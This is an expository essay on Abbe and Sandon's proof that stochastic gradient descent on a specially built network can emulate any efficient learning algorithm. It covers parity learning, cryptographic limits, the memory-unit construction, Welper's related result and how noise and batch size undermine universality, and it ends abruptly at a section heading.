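# Can Gradient Descent Emulate Any Efficient Learning Algorithm, and Does That Make Training Unpredictable?

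## What would it mean for a training method to be able to learn anything learnable?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The standard way to train one is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which compares the network's output with the correct answer on one example after another and shifts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. The mathematicians Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that SGD, run on a suitably built network, can learn whatever any efficient algorithm can learn. We call this property learning universality. If training can carry out arbitrary efficient computations, then predicting what a network will learn might take as much computation as training it. How far that inference holds depends on what "learn", "efficient" and "any" mean in the theorem.

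### Networks, loss and the gradient step

Formally, a network is a graph of vertices joined by one-way edges, without loops. The input vertices hold the bits of an input $x$. Every other vertex $v$ adds up the values arriving from its predecessors, each multiplied by the weight on the connecting edge, and applies a fixed non-linear function $\sigma$, the activation:

$$o_v=\sigma\Big(\sum_{u\to v} w_{uv}\,o_u\Big)$$

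A common activation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The value at the output vertex is the prediction $f_w(x)$, where $w$ stands for all the weights together. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the prediction lies from the correct label $y$; the squared loss, for instance, is $\tfrac12(f_w(x)-y)^2$. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight grows. SGD moves each weight a small step the other way:

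$$w^{(t+1)}=w^{(t)}-\gamma\,\nabla_w\,\ell\big(f_{w^{(t)}}(x_t),\,y_t\big)$$

Here $(x_t,y_t)$ is a fresh labelled example and $\gamma$ is the step size. Suppose the network is $f_w(x)=wx$, with one weight that starts at 0, and the example is $x=1$, $y=1$. The loss is 0.5 and the gradient is $(wx-y)x=-1$. With $\gamma=0.1$, the weight moves to 0.1 and the loss on this example falls to 0.405.

In this pure form each step uses a single example. Practitioners usually average the gradient over a mini-batch of $b$ fresh examples, so $T$ steps use $Tb$ examples. Full-batch gradient descent fixes a training set of $m$ examples at the outset and averages over the whole set at every step, so it needs only $m$ examples however long it runs, as *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) points out. The limiting case, as the batch size grows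 to infinity, is the population gradient, which is the average over the entire data distribution. Nobody can normally compute it, but it is a convenient idealisation. *On the universality of deep learning*, the conference version of Abbe and Sandon's paper, calls training with it "perfect" gradient descent.

Batch size matters a great deal for universality, even though a larger batch only gives a steadier estimate of the same direction. The parity problem at the end of this section shows why.

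### What counts as a learning problem

If the function to be learned is known in advance, there is nothing to learn. One can set the weights by hand so that the network computes the function before training begins. Abbe and Sandon exclude this trick by making the target random. Nature draws an unknown function $F$ from a known probability distribution over functions that assign one of two labels to each string of $n$ bits. Inputs $X$ come independently from a second distribution. The learner sees pairs $(X_i,F(X_i))$ and must then label a new input $X$. It achieves accuracy $\alpha$ if

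$$\Pr\big[\hat F(X)=F(X)\big]\ \ge\ \alpha ,$$

where $\hat F$ is the function it has arrived at and the probability runs over the draw of $F$, the examples, the new input and any coin flips in the algorithm. The two labels are about equally common, so guessing scores one half. The designer of the network may tailor its wiring and starting weights to the distribution of functions, but must fix both before nature draws $F$.

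An algorithm is "efficient" if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of computing steps stays below some fixed power of the input size $n$. For $n=100$, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes $2^n$ needs about $1.3\times10^{30}$. The definition is loose enough to include algorithms that take $n^{50}$ steps. Theorists accept this because the boundary between efficient and inefficient hardly depends on the details of the computer.

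Learning theory has an older standard, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes a PAC learner for a class of functions as one that works for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs. Given random labelled examples, it must produce, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a hypothesis that is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new inputs from the same distribution. The hypothesis can take any form that is quick to evaluate. PAC learning is stricter than Abbe and Sandon's standard, which concerns average performance over a randomly drawn function. Impossibility results are therefore stronger in their setting, because a learner that cannot beat guessing on an average member of a class cannot PAC-learn the class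 either.

A statistical query (SQ) learner, a more restricted kind introduced by Michael Kearns, never sees individual examples. It submits a property of labelled examples and a tolerance $\tau$, and receives the frequency of that property in the population, correct to within $\tau$. For example, it might ask how often bit 3 and the label both equal 1, to within 0.01. About $1/\tau^2$ examples, here 10,000, are enough to answer such a query by counting. Kearns wanted algorithms that still work when some labels are randomly flipped, and averages can still be estimated from such data. Every entry of a population gradient is also an average over the data, so gradient descent that uses population gradients of limited accuracy is a statistical query learner, whatever the network's architecture.

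### Representation, samples and optimisation

A network can learn a function only if some setting of its weights computes the function, there are enough examples to single it out, and training reaches suitable weights. Theorists have long known how to meet the first two conditions.

If an algorithm computes a function of bits in time $T(n)$, a neural network of size on the order of $T(n)^2$ can represent that function. Any function computable in polynomial time can therefore be represented by a network of polynomial size.

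As regards samples, a short calculation is enough. Let $H$ be a finite set of candidate functions, and let the learner pick any candidate that agrees with all $m$ examples. A bad candidate, one with error above $\varepsilon$, survives $m$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m\le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Summing over all candidates shows that no bad one survives, except with probability $\delta$, once

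$$m\ \ge\ \frac1\varepsilon\Big(\ln|H|+\ln\frac1\delta\Big).$$

With $2^{100}$ candidates, 1% error and 99% confidence, this comes to about 7,400 examples. The number of examples depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, which is roughly the length of the description needed to specify one candidate. Functions with polynomial-size circuits have polynomial-length descriptions so, as Servedio notes, a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn any of them if running time is unlimited.

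The difficulty is running time. The calculation assumes that the learner finds a candidate that fits, but it doesn't include a method for finding one. Trying $2^{100}$ candidates at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. The familiar statement that neural networks can represent any function does not address this third demand.

The most direct way to meet this standard would be an algorithm that finds the best-fitting weights for any training set. But finding them is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and hardly anyone expects a polynomial-time method for all of those. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved this for a network with just two hidden units that output 0 or 1, and *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites their result as the start of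 a long line of extensions. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues add that the problem remains hard even when a network of the same shape generated the labels, which guarantees that a perfect fit exists. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that minimising the squared error of a single ReLU is also NP-hard, even approximately. For two ReLUs, *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020) reports hardness even on data that such a pair fits exactly. Froese and Hertrich showed in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) that training remains NP-hard even when the number of inputs is small and fixed.

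These theorems concern only the search for weights in a prescribed architecture, and a learner that may answer in another form can sometimes avoid the obstacle. Servedio's survey gives the example of formulas that join three AND-terms by OR, such as "($x_1$ and $x_2$) or ($x_3$ and not $x_5$) or $x_4$". Finding such a formula to fit given data is NP-hard, because the task can encode the problem of colouring a graph with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Each vertex becomes a positive example with a 0 in that vertex's position and 1s elsewhere, and each edge becomes a negative example with 0s in the positions of its two endpoints. Some three-term formula fits these examples if and only if such a colouring exists, with each term corresponding to a colour. But any three-term formula can be multiplied out into an AND of short OR-clauses, and a learner allowed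 to output formulas of this second type succeeds in polynomial time, so the difficulty came from the required format of the answer. Abbe and Sandon have the same kind of freedom, since they choose the network. NP-hardness rules out one way to prove universality, which is to show that SGD always finds the best fit, but it does not rule out universality itself.

### What no efficient learner can do

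Cryptography sets a firmer limit, because it applies to every efficient learner, whatever form its answer takes. A pseudorandom function family is a collection of functions, each selected by a secret key and quick to compute, that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from truly random functions. Valiant observed in 1984 that no efficient algorithm can learn such a family. If one could, we could train it on examples from an unknown source and check its hypothesis on a few hundred fresh inputs. The hypothesis would predict well if the source were a keyed function, but would be right only about half the time if the source were truly random, because the labels of fresh inputs would be coin flips. The learner would therefore give us an efficient test that separates the two cases, which by definition does not exist. Networks can represent these functions, and a modest number of examples determines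 the key, so the only obstacle to learning them is computation.

Kearns and Valiant later derived a similar limit from public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can encrypt her own messages and pair each ciphertext with its message, which gives her as many labelled examples of the decryption function as she likes. If that function were efficiently learnable, she could use these examples to learn to decrypt other people's messages.

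It is not yet clear how simple a function can be and still be protected in this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, presents such a result for threshold networks of depth two. It cautions that the theorem does not make practical networks unlearnable, because the hardness depends on the distribution of inputs that the encryption scheme generates. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) shows that learning can be hard even with an ordinary distribution. Its hard functions are ReLU networks with two hidden layers, the inputs are uniform on a finite grid, and the labels contain no noise. No polynomial-time learner succeeds, not even one that runs on a quantum computer, if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. The target function is still special, because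 it has a secret built into its weights. Exhaustive search would recover this secret from a number of examples proportional to its length, but it does not run in polynomial time.

All of these limits rest on unproved assumptions, and for now they have to. If every problem with quickly checkable solutions were also quickly solvable (P = NP), a computer could efficiently find a small circuit that fits the data, and by the sample calculation above, that would amount to learning the function. Few people in the field consider this a serious possibility.

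Universality must therefore be defined relative to what efficient algorithms can learn. A training method is universal if, whenever some polynomial-time algorithm reaches accuracy $\alpha$ on a learning problem from polynomially many examples, the method also reaches $\alpha$, up to an error that vanishes as $n$ grows, using a polynomial-size network and polynomially many steps. A universal method may still do no better than guessing on problems where no efficient algorithm does better. Abbe and Sandon proved that SGD is universal in this sense.

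### The parity problem

The standard test of such a claim is a problem that is easy for one kind of efficient algorithm and infeasible for another. The problem has a hidden subset $S$ of the $n$ input positions, chosen uniformly at random from all $2^n$ subsets. Each input is a uniformly random string of $n$ bits, and its label is 1 if an odd number of the bits at positions in $S$ are 1, and 0 otherwise.

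With four bits there are 16 possible subsets. Write $s_i=1$ if position $i$ belongs to $S$ and $s_i=0$ if it does not. Every labelled example is then a linear equation in the unknowns $s_1,\dots,s_4$, in arithmetic where $1+1=0$:

| Input (bits 1 to 4) | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | $s_1+s_2=1$ |
| 0110 | 1 | $s_2+s_3=1$ |
| 0011 | 0 | $s_3+s_4=0$ |
| 1011 | 1 | $s_1+s_3+s_4=1$ |

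Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of adding equations to remove unknowns, solves the system. Adding the first equation to the fourth removes $s_1$ and leaves $s_2+s_3+s_4=0$. Adding the second equation to this leaves $s_4=1$. The third then gives $s_3=1$, the second $s_2=0$ and the first $s_1=1$. The hidden subset is $\{1,3,4\}$. Each equation halved the number of possible subsets, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1.

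The method scales well. Random examples are sometimes redundant, so it needs a few more than $n$. Any particular wrong subset agrees with $m$ random examples with probability $2^{-m}$, and there are fewer than $2^n$ wrong subsets, so the chance that any of them agrees with all $m$ examples is below $2^{n-m}$. For 100 bits, 120 examples leave a risk of less than one in a million, and the elimination takes on the order of $n^3$, or a million, elementary operations. However, a single wrong label can make the answer wrong, and if a constant fraction of the labels is wrong, the best algorithm that Servedio reports takes time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$.

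Suppose a learner that sees only averages tries the subset $\{1,3\}$, which is correct except for the missing position 4. Its predictions match the true labels exactly when bit 4 is 0, which happens on 8 of the 16 inputs. The subset $\{2\}$, which shares no positions with the true subset, also matches on 8 of 16, so the nearly correct guess scores no better than the unrelated one.

The general reason is brief. Write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$ (with $-1$ for a bit that is set), so that the parity over $S$ becomes a product, $\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i$. Multiply two parities together and every position they share contributes $x_i^2=1$ and drops out. What is left is the parity over the positions in which the two subsets differ. Under uniform inputs each $x_i$ averages to zero independently of the others, hence

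$$\mathbb E\big[\chi_S(X)\,\chi_T(X)\big]=0\qquad\text{whenever } S\neq T .$$

Different parities are uncorrelated, so no single predictor can correlate strongly with many of them. For any fixed function with values $\pm1$, the squares of its correlations with all $2^n$ parities sum to 1, so they average $2^{-n}$. That is $1/16$ for four bits and about $8\times10^{-31}$ for a hundred. A population average is therefore almost the same whichever subset defines the target parity, and a very small rounding error can erase the difference. Kearns used this to prove that no efficient statistical query algorithm learns parities, and the proof needs no assumption about P and NP or about cryptography.

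Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) note in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that standard networks can compute any parity with a size that grows only linearly in the number of bits, so limited capacity does not explain the failure. Gaussian elimination succeeds because it uses the exact bits and label of each example, and SGD with one example per step has access to the same information. According to Abbe and Sandon, the decisive difference is that the gradient from a single example retains details that averaging over the whole population cancels out.

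## How does a network trained by SGD run another algorithm?

Abbe and Sandon prove universality by construction. They take an efficient learning algorithm and build a network whose weights change under SGD as the algorithm's memory would. The network's wiring and starting weights contain the whole algorithm, and SGD is used only to write to memory.

### The theorems

Theorem 1 in Abbe and Sandon's conference paper is the universality claim from the previous section. If a polynomial-time algorithm reaches accuracy $\alpha$ from polynomially many examples, then SGD on a suitable polynomial-size network reaches $\alpha-o(1)$ in polynomially many steps, where the gap $o(1)$ vanishes as $n$ grows. Each step uses one fresh example and a step size, or learning rate, $\gamma$. A computer can construct the network and its starting weights in polynomial time.

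Each example carries two extra input bits, $R$ and $R'$, which are independent fair coin flips and reveal nothing about the target. The network trains on inputs $(X,R,R')$ with labels $F(X)$. $R$ supplies the random bits that randomised algorithms need, and $R'$ compensates for the network never receiving the label as an input.

Theorem 2 adds errors to the weights. Suppose the algorithm needs $t$ examples. Then a suitable network still reaches accuracy $\alpha-o(1)$ after SGD on $t$ examples if, at every step, every weight shifts by an additional amount of up to

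$$\frac{1}{n^2t}.$$

For $n=100$ and $t=1{,}000$ that is $10^{-7}$ per step, so no weight drifts by more than $10^{-4}$ over the run. This version uses the squared loss, a constant learning rate and one extra random bit per example. The theorem answers the concern that Theorem 1 relies on infinitely precise arithmetic, for instance by storing information in the far decimal places of a weight.

In both theorems, the network may depend on the learning problem. Corollary 1 removes most of this dependence. For any constant $c$, a single network with one set of starting weights works for every problem on which some algorithm reaches accuracy $\alpha$ using at most $n^c$ examples and $n^c$ computing steps per example. SGD on this network reaches accuracy $\alpha-o(1)$ in polynomial time, even with polynomially small noise. The construction can run any polynomial-time algorithm on the training data,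 not just learning algorithms, which is why Abbe and Sandon call SGD training P-complete.

Abbe and Sandon (2018) sketched the emulation in about a page of prose at the end of *Provable limitations of deep learning*, a paper on functions that gradient methods fail to learn. The complete proof followed in January 2020. The peer-reviewed journal version, *Polynomial-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2023), makes the same universality claim, including the tolerance to noise.

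### A learner as a circuit

A learning algorithm that works through examples one at a time repeats the same operation. It holds some bits $b$ in memory, receives an example $(x,y)$ and perhaps a random bit $r$, and replaces its memory with

$$b' = A(b,x,y,r).$$

After seeing enough examples, the algorithm predicts the label of a new input from that input and the final contents of its memory. If it runs in polynomial time, it uses polynomially many bits of memory, and a circuit with polynomially many AND, OR and NOT gates can compute both the update $A$ and the prediction.

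Turning a circuit into a network is routine, but training that network raises two problems. First, SGD normally changes every weight, so it would soon ruin the circuit. Second, the network must store $b$ in its weights, because the values at its vertices disappear after each example. Abbe and Sandon therefore need one set of weights that SGD never changes and another that it changes exactly as the circuit specifies.

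### Gates that SGD leaves alone

Both parts depend on an unusual activation function. It equals $x^3$ for inputs between $-1$ and $1$, $-2$ for inputs below $-3/2$, and $2$ for inputs above $3/2$. Smooth curves join the pieces.

In the part of the network that computes the circuit, Abbe and Sandon represent a 1 by the value 2 and a 0 by the value $-2$. An AND gate is a vertex with a weight of 1 from each of its two inputs and a weight of $-2$ from a vertex that always outputs 1. If both inputs are 2, the total is $2+2-2=2$ and the gate outputs 2. If one input is $-2$, the total is $-2$, and if both are, the total is $-6$, so the gate outputs $-2$ in both cases. Changing the weight of $-2$ to $+2$ gives an OR gate, and a single incoming weight of $-1$ gives a NOT gate.

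The total input to each of these gates always has magnitude at least 2, where the activation function is flat. The gradient for a weight has as one factor the slope of the activation at the vertex the weight leads to. Here that slope is zero, so the gradient is zero and SGD doesn't change the weight. The zero slope also stops any gradient from passing back through the gate to earlier weights. This part of the network can therefore carry out an arbitrary computation on every example throughout training without changing.

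### Storing a bit in a weight

The memory consists of many copies of a small unit, each holding one bit. In each unit, an edge runs from a vertex that always outputs 2 to a vertex $v_1$. The edge's weight has magnitude just under $0.5$, and it is positive when the bit is 0 and negative when the bit is 1. The output of $v_1$ is then close to $+1$ or $-1$, and the circuit reads the bit from that output.

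SGD can change this weight only if the network's output depends on it, so a chain of further vertices connects $v_1$ to the output vertex. A control vertex partway along the chain lets the signal pass when it outputs 0. When it outputs 2, it sends a negative amount that cancels the signal, so the next vertex receives a total of 0. The function $x^3$ has value 0 and slope 0 at that point, so the chain contributes nothing to the output and carries no gradient back. The circuit sets the control vertices, which determine which weights SGD can change on the current example.

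The signal becomes extremely faint along the way, because every vertex cubes its input. With the largest starting weights that the construction allows, the values along an open chain are:

| Vertex | Incoming weight | Total input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $v_2$ | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0.024 |
| $v_3$ | 0.167 | 0.0040 | $6.4\times10^{-8}$ |
| $v_4$ | 0.096 | $6.2\times10^{-9}$ | $2.4\times10^{-25}$ |
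| $v_5$ | 0.056 | $1.3\times10^{-26}$ | $2.3\times10^{-78}$ |
| Output vertex | 0.032 | $7.5\times10^{-80}$ from this chain | |

The network must output exactly $+1$ or $-1$, and the chains are the only edges that lead to the output vertex. Each open chain contributes $1/M$, where $M$ is about $1.3\times10^{79}$, so producing one output takes $M$ open chains. Every unit also has a second branch that contributes $-1/M$, which is used when the output must be $-1$. To change 30 bits of the algorithm's memory, the circuit opens the chains of the 30 corresponding units and those of $M-30$ padding units, whose contents do not matter.

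Suppose a unit holds a 0, with weight $0.5$, the example has label $+1$, and the algorithm's next step should change the bit to a 1. SGD's update depends on the network's output.

If the output is $-1$, it differs from the label by $-2$. The squared loss is 4, and its derivative with respect to the output is $2\times(-2)=-4$. The slope of $x^3$ at $-1$ is 3, so the derivative with respect to the total input of the output vertex is $-12$. The signal from our weight has passed through five cubings on its way, and its contribution to that total is therefore proportional to the 243rd power of the weight. A contribution of $-1/M$ then has the derivative $-243/(0.5M)=-486/M$. The gradient for the weight is the product,

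$$(-12)\times\Big(-\frac{486}{M}\Big)=\frac{5832}{M}\approx4.4\times10^{-76}.$$

Abbe and Sandon set the learning rate to $M/5832$, or about $2.3\times10^{75}$. The two huge factors cancel, so the step has size 1 and moves the weight from $0.5$ to $-0.5$, which sets the bit to 1.

If the output is $+1$, it equals the label, so the loss and its derivative are zero. Every gradient in the network is therefore zero, the weight stays at $0.5$, and the bit stays 0.

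A successful write also reverses the signs of the other weights along the open chain. Successive weights differ by a factor of $\sqrt3$, so the same learning rate reverses each of them exactly. There are two edges before the chain splits into two branches and four edges in each branch, so the sign changes cancel in pairs and the chain's contribution keeps its sign. The unit is then ready for the next write, and another reversal would restore the original weight of $0.5$.

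Theorem 1 as printed has a learning rate that tends to zero as $n$ grows, which does not match this construction. In the proof, the rate grows roughly in proportion to the size of the circuit, and the restatement that accompanies the proof only requires the rate to be positive. The rate is still polynomial, so universality is unaffected.

### Reading a label that the network never sees

The new memory $A(b,x,y,r)$ depends on the label $y$. But the label appears only in the loss, after the network has produced its output, so the circuit cannot use it when setting the switches.

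The circuit instead uses the extra random bit $R'$ as a guess at the label. It computes the new memory $A(b,x,R',r)$ from this guess, opens the chains of the units that would have to change, and makes the network output the opposite of the guess. If the guess is right, the output is wrong, and the resulting gradient writes the intended bits. Otherwise the output is correct, so there is no gradient and the memory doesn't change. This ensures that memory is only updated using the true label. In the example above, the write succeeded because the guess was $+1$ and the output was $-1$.

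The guess has to be random. If the network instead output its best current prediction, it could learn only from the examples it got wrong. The examples stored in memory would then follow a different distribution from the one in the theorem, and an algorithm that works well on the original distribution might fail on the new one. If the network guesses by coin flip, it stores each example with probability one half, whatever the input and label, so the stored examples follow the original distribution.

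The network needs a little over twice as many examples as the original algorithm. If the algorithm is randomised, the network may also need about two extra examples for every random bit the algorithm uses. After accepting a set number of examples, the circuit switches from guessing to predicting. It then produces its output using only padding units, without changing the stored bits. The proof allows for $n$ times as many examples as the algorithm needs, so the coin flips are very unlikely to leave too few. The small remaining chance of failure accounts for the $o(1)$ loss in accuracy.

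Abbe and Sandon illustrate the process with parities. The memory has room for $n$ examples of $n+1$ bits each, plus a counter. For each new input, the circuit checks whether some combination of the stored inputs sums to it modulo 2. If so, the circuit adds their labels and outputs the result. If not, the example contains new information, and the circuit tries to store it with the guess as its label.

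With four bits, this takes 20 bits of memory and a three-bit counter. In the previous section's examples, the hidden subset was $\{1,3,4\}$. The input 1100 arrives first, with label 1. If the guess is 1, the network outputs 0, which is wrong, so SGD stores the example. If the guess is 0, the network outputs 1, which is correct, and the example is lost. If the network eventually stores 1100, 0110, 0011 and 1011 with their labels, it can label the new input 1111. This input is the sum of 1100 and 0011, whose labels are 1 and 0, so the network outputs 1. That is correct because all three bits in the hidden subset are set. The procedure needs roughly $2n$ examples, or 200 for 100-bit inputs, compared with the 120 that were enough for Gaussian elimination.

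Learning parities doesn't even require the random bits. A learner can recover a parity from examples that all have the same label, so the guess can be the same every time.

### Memory that tolerates noise

This memory unit breaks down if the weights are slightly off. A closed chain relies on exact cancellation, and with a small error the next vertex receives a tiny input instead of 0. The slope there is then no longer exactly zero, so SGD shifts the weights a little, which increases the error and makes later shifts larger. Reversing a weight also tends to magnify any error it already has. Abbe and Sandon therefore redesigned the memory for Theorem 2.

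They made the activation function exactly zero on a small interval around 0, so that approximate cancellation is enough to close a chain. They also wrote to each unit at most once, so errors cannot build up over repeated reversals. Instead of guessing, the network always outputs approximately $1/2$ during the learning phase, which is wrong for both labels. If the label is $+1$, the error is $-1/2$ and the derivative of the squared loss is $-1$. If the label is $-1$, the error is $3/2$ and the derivative is 3. The two labels therefore move a weight in opposite directions, one three times as far as the other. A weight that starts at $0.25$ goes up by $0.25$ to $0.5$ if the label is $+1$, and down by $0.75$ to $-0.5$ if it is $-1$. The sign of the new weight records the label, and a weight still at $0.25$ means that nothing has been written to the unit.

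This design uses every example, but the network has to store all of them. It has a separate unit for each combination of step, input position and bit value, which makes $2nt$ units in total, or 200,000 for 1,000 examples of 100 bits. At the end, a single circuit reads the stored training set and runs the whole learning algorithm on it at once.

The proof of noise tolerance assumes that $n$ exceeds $2^{67}\cdot3^6$, or about $10^{23}$ input bits. At that size, no weight may drift by more than about $10^{-46}$ over the whole run. The learning rate is constant, but its value is about $2\times10^{83}$. Theorem 2 shows that the emulation does not depend on infinite precision, but it gives no guarantee for inputs of a realistic length. The theorem matters because the same kind of noise is enough to make training on large averages fail.

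### One network for every problem

One of the reviewers of Abbe and Sandon's conference paper objected to the word "universal". In Theorem 1, the network depends on the algorithm that it emulates, and whoever knows a suitable algorithm already knows a good deal about the problem. The reviewer wanted an architecture and starting weights that depend on neither. The dispute concerns the order of two quantifiers:

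$$\text{for every problem there is a network}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\text{there is a network for every problem.}$$

Theorem 1 has the order on the left, and a truly universal learner would have the order on the right. Corollary 1 is in between, because for every $c$ it gives one network that works for every problem learnable within the bound $n^c$. The reviewer raised the score after the authors' reply but noted that the reply had settled only some of the questions.

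To prove the corollary, one applies the same construction to a general procedure that tries out programs. Abbe and Sandon describe it in the long version of the paper:

1. List every program that is at most $\log\log n$ bits long.
2. Train all of them side by side on the same $n^c$ examples. If a program takes more than $n^c$ steps on an example, interrupt it and move on to the next example.
3. Test all of them on $n^c$ further examples, and count an interrupted attempt as an error.
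4. Keep the function learned by the program with the best score.

Any particular learning algorithm has a fixed length, whereas $\log\log n$ grows without limit, so the algorithm is on the list once $n$ is large enough. The list has only on the order of $\log n$ entries, so $n^c$ test examples are enough to measure all their accuracies to within about $n^{-c/2}\log n$, and the program that scores highest is almost as good as the best one on the list. The network's designer only needs to know the bound $c$ about the problem.

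However, $\log\log n$ grows very slowly. With a million input bits and logarithms to base 2, it is about 4.3, so the list contains only programs of up to four bits. A program of 1,000 bits, the length of a short paragraph of text, does not enter the list until $n$ reaches $2^{2^{1000}}$. Including longer programs would help, but each additional bit doubles the number of programs and the work. The corollary proves that one network can suffice in the limit, but no practical network would learn anything interesting this way.

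Running the procedure also takes a lot of data and computation. It uses $2n^c$ examples, and the guessing roughly doubles that number. On each example, the circuit has to simulate up to $n^c$ steps of every program. For $n=100$ and $c=3$, that means about four million examples, with up to a million simulated steps per program on each.

The bound must be fixed beforehand because the network cannot grow during training. Its size determines how many bits it can store and how much it can compute between examples. No single polynomial exceeds all others, so for any choice of $c$, some polynomial-time algorithms need more memory or computation than the bound allows. Parities show the effect of limited memory. Ran Raz proved that learning them requires either on the order of $n^2$ bits of memory or exponentially many examples. Abbe and Sandon conclude that SGD cannot learn parities in polynomial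 time on a network with far fewer than $n^2/\log n$ weights of ordinary precision, even though much smaller networks can represent every parity.

Abbe and Sandon describe a variant in which the designer bounds only the memory and the time needed to evaluate the learned function. An algorithm that needs more time per example can ignore new examples while it continues to compute. If the required number of examples is unknown, the procedure searches for the program that does best after one example, then after two, four, eight and so on. Because the network cannot detect when learning is complete, it mostly predicts, and it tries to learn only when its running count of errors reaches a perfect square. Learning attempts therefore become rarer and reduce accuracy less and less, but a problem that would take $N$ examples now takes roughly $N^2$. This variant has no easy counterpart when there is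 noise.

I think the corollary answers the reviewer's objection as well as any result of this kind could, since every learner of limited size fails on problems that need more memory than it has, as does an ordinary computer. But the objection does show that the generality comes from a program inside the network that searches through other programs. SGD would write bits just as readily for a program that learns nothing.

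### What the construction is for

Abbe and Sandon admit in the conference paper that there may be no practical reason to replace a learning algorithm with SGD on an emulating network. In the long version, they call the choice of network and training parameters "in many ways unreasonable". Nobody uses this activation function, the learning rate is so high that every step overshoots the minimum, and running the algorithm directly is far more efficient. They made the same admission in 2018.

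Some of the construction's extreme values are avoidable. The $10^{79}$ memory units come from the repeated cubing, and an activation that raised small inputs to the power $11/9$ instead would lower the minimum to about 1,000. Abbe and Sandon also outline, without proof, an emulation with a lower learning rate. Its memory weights would start at a local maximum of the loss, so a slight push in either direction would send them towards a final value. Most steps would involve no learning, which would give the weights time to settle.

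The theorem is useful mainly as a warning to other theorists. A proof that deep learning fails on some efficiently learnable problem needs a further assumption about the network, its starting weights, the noise or the batch size, because without one the emulating network is a counterexample. It is unclear whether the theorem has any bearing on networks that people actually train, a doubt that another conference reviewer raised despite liking the result.

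### Welper's extended network

Welper (2020) gives a second construction in *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training*. He starts with an existing network and any algorithm that computes good weights for it from a training set. He describes the algorithm as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a finite set of internal states and reads and writes symbols on tapes. He then adds layers to the network so that gradient descent on the extended network carries out the algorithm. After training, the extended network gives the same outputs as the original network would with the computed weights.

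The first step of training copies the labels into weights set aside for them. It can do this because the gradient of $\tfrac12(z-y)^2$ at $z=0$ is $-y$, so a step of size 1 moves $z$ from 0 to $y$. It also flips a switch that connects the output to the added layers, and each later step of gradient descent runs one step of the Turing machine. When the machine halts, a last step flips the switch back, and the original network reads its weights from the machine's tape. If the machine takes $k$ steps, training takes $k+1$.

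Welper makes gradient descent follow the machine by assigning each machine state to a corner of a simplex, the higher-dimensional analogue of a triangle. He designs the loss so that, from each corner, the direction of steepest descent leads towards the corner for the next state. The weights are updated with the Frank–Wolfe method, a form of gradient descent that keeps them within a region such as the simplex. With a step size of 1, each update moves them from one corner to the next.

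If the loss must never increase during training, the corners have to represent every possible content of the tapes. For a machine with 10 internal states and two tapes of 100 cells, the added layers could be about $10^{65}$ vertices wide. Welper concedes that a network of that size could instead store a table of all possible answers. Allowing the loss to rise lets the tapes have their own weights, and a width of about 440, plus room for the labels, is then enough. In this smaller version, as in Abbe and Sandon's, gradient updates change the memory, and most steps do not bring the network closer to a good fit.

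Welper's theorem has the same order of quantifiers as Theorem 1, since the extended network depends on the Turing machine. He too says he does not intend the construction for practical computation. The construction needs operations that ordinary SGD on a plain network lacks, in particular "stop-gradient" commands, which treat a quantity as constant when derivatives are computed. Without them, a gradient step on a term that penalises the difference between a tape cell and the machine's state would change both, so the machine could not read a symbol without overwriting it.

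Abbe and Sandon's result differs from Welper's most in how it uses data. Their network receives a fresh example at each step, and their theorem guarantees accuracy on new inputs. Welper uses full-batch descent, and its accuracy on new inputs depends entirely on the algorithm it reproduces. Averaging over many examples preserves the information he needs because the extended network has a separate weight for every label and the analysis assumes exact arithmetic.

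## When do noise, batch size and rounding destroy the universality?

Real computers make small errors, unlike the machines in Welper's analysis. When SGD averages the gradient over many examples, the result may differ between target functions by less than those errors. So whether SGD remains universal depends on how many examples it averages over in each step and how accurately the computer stores the result.

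### What an average loses

In the parity problem, as described earlier, averaging over the population cancels nearly all information about the hidden subset. Abbe and Sandon bound what remains of it in any one entry of the gradient. Let $g(x,y)$ be the gradient entry for input $x$ and label $y$, and let $Y$ be a coin flip that has nothing to do with the input $X$. Then

$$\sum_{S}\Big(\mathbb E\,g\big(X,\chi_S(X)\big)-\mathbb E\,g(X,Y)\Big)^2\ \le\ \mathbb E\,g(X,Y)^2 ,$$

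where the sum runs over all $2^n$ subsets. If $g$ never exceeds 1 in magnitude, the squared differences average at most $2^{-n}$. A typical difference is then at most about $2^{-n/2}$, or $9\times10^{-16}$ for 100 bits. Training on a parity thus gives almost the same population gradient as training on coin flips, and an error of $10^{-12}$ is enough to hide which of the two is happening.

Noise of this size would be harmless in the labels, because a learner could round it away and run Gaussian elimination as before. It is harmful here because it enters after the averaging.

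### The lower bound on error

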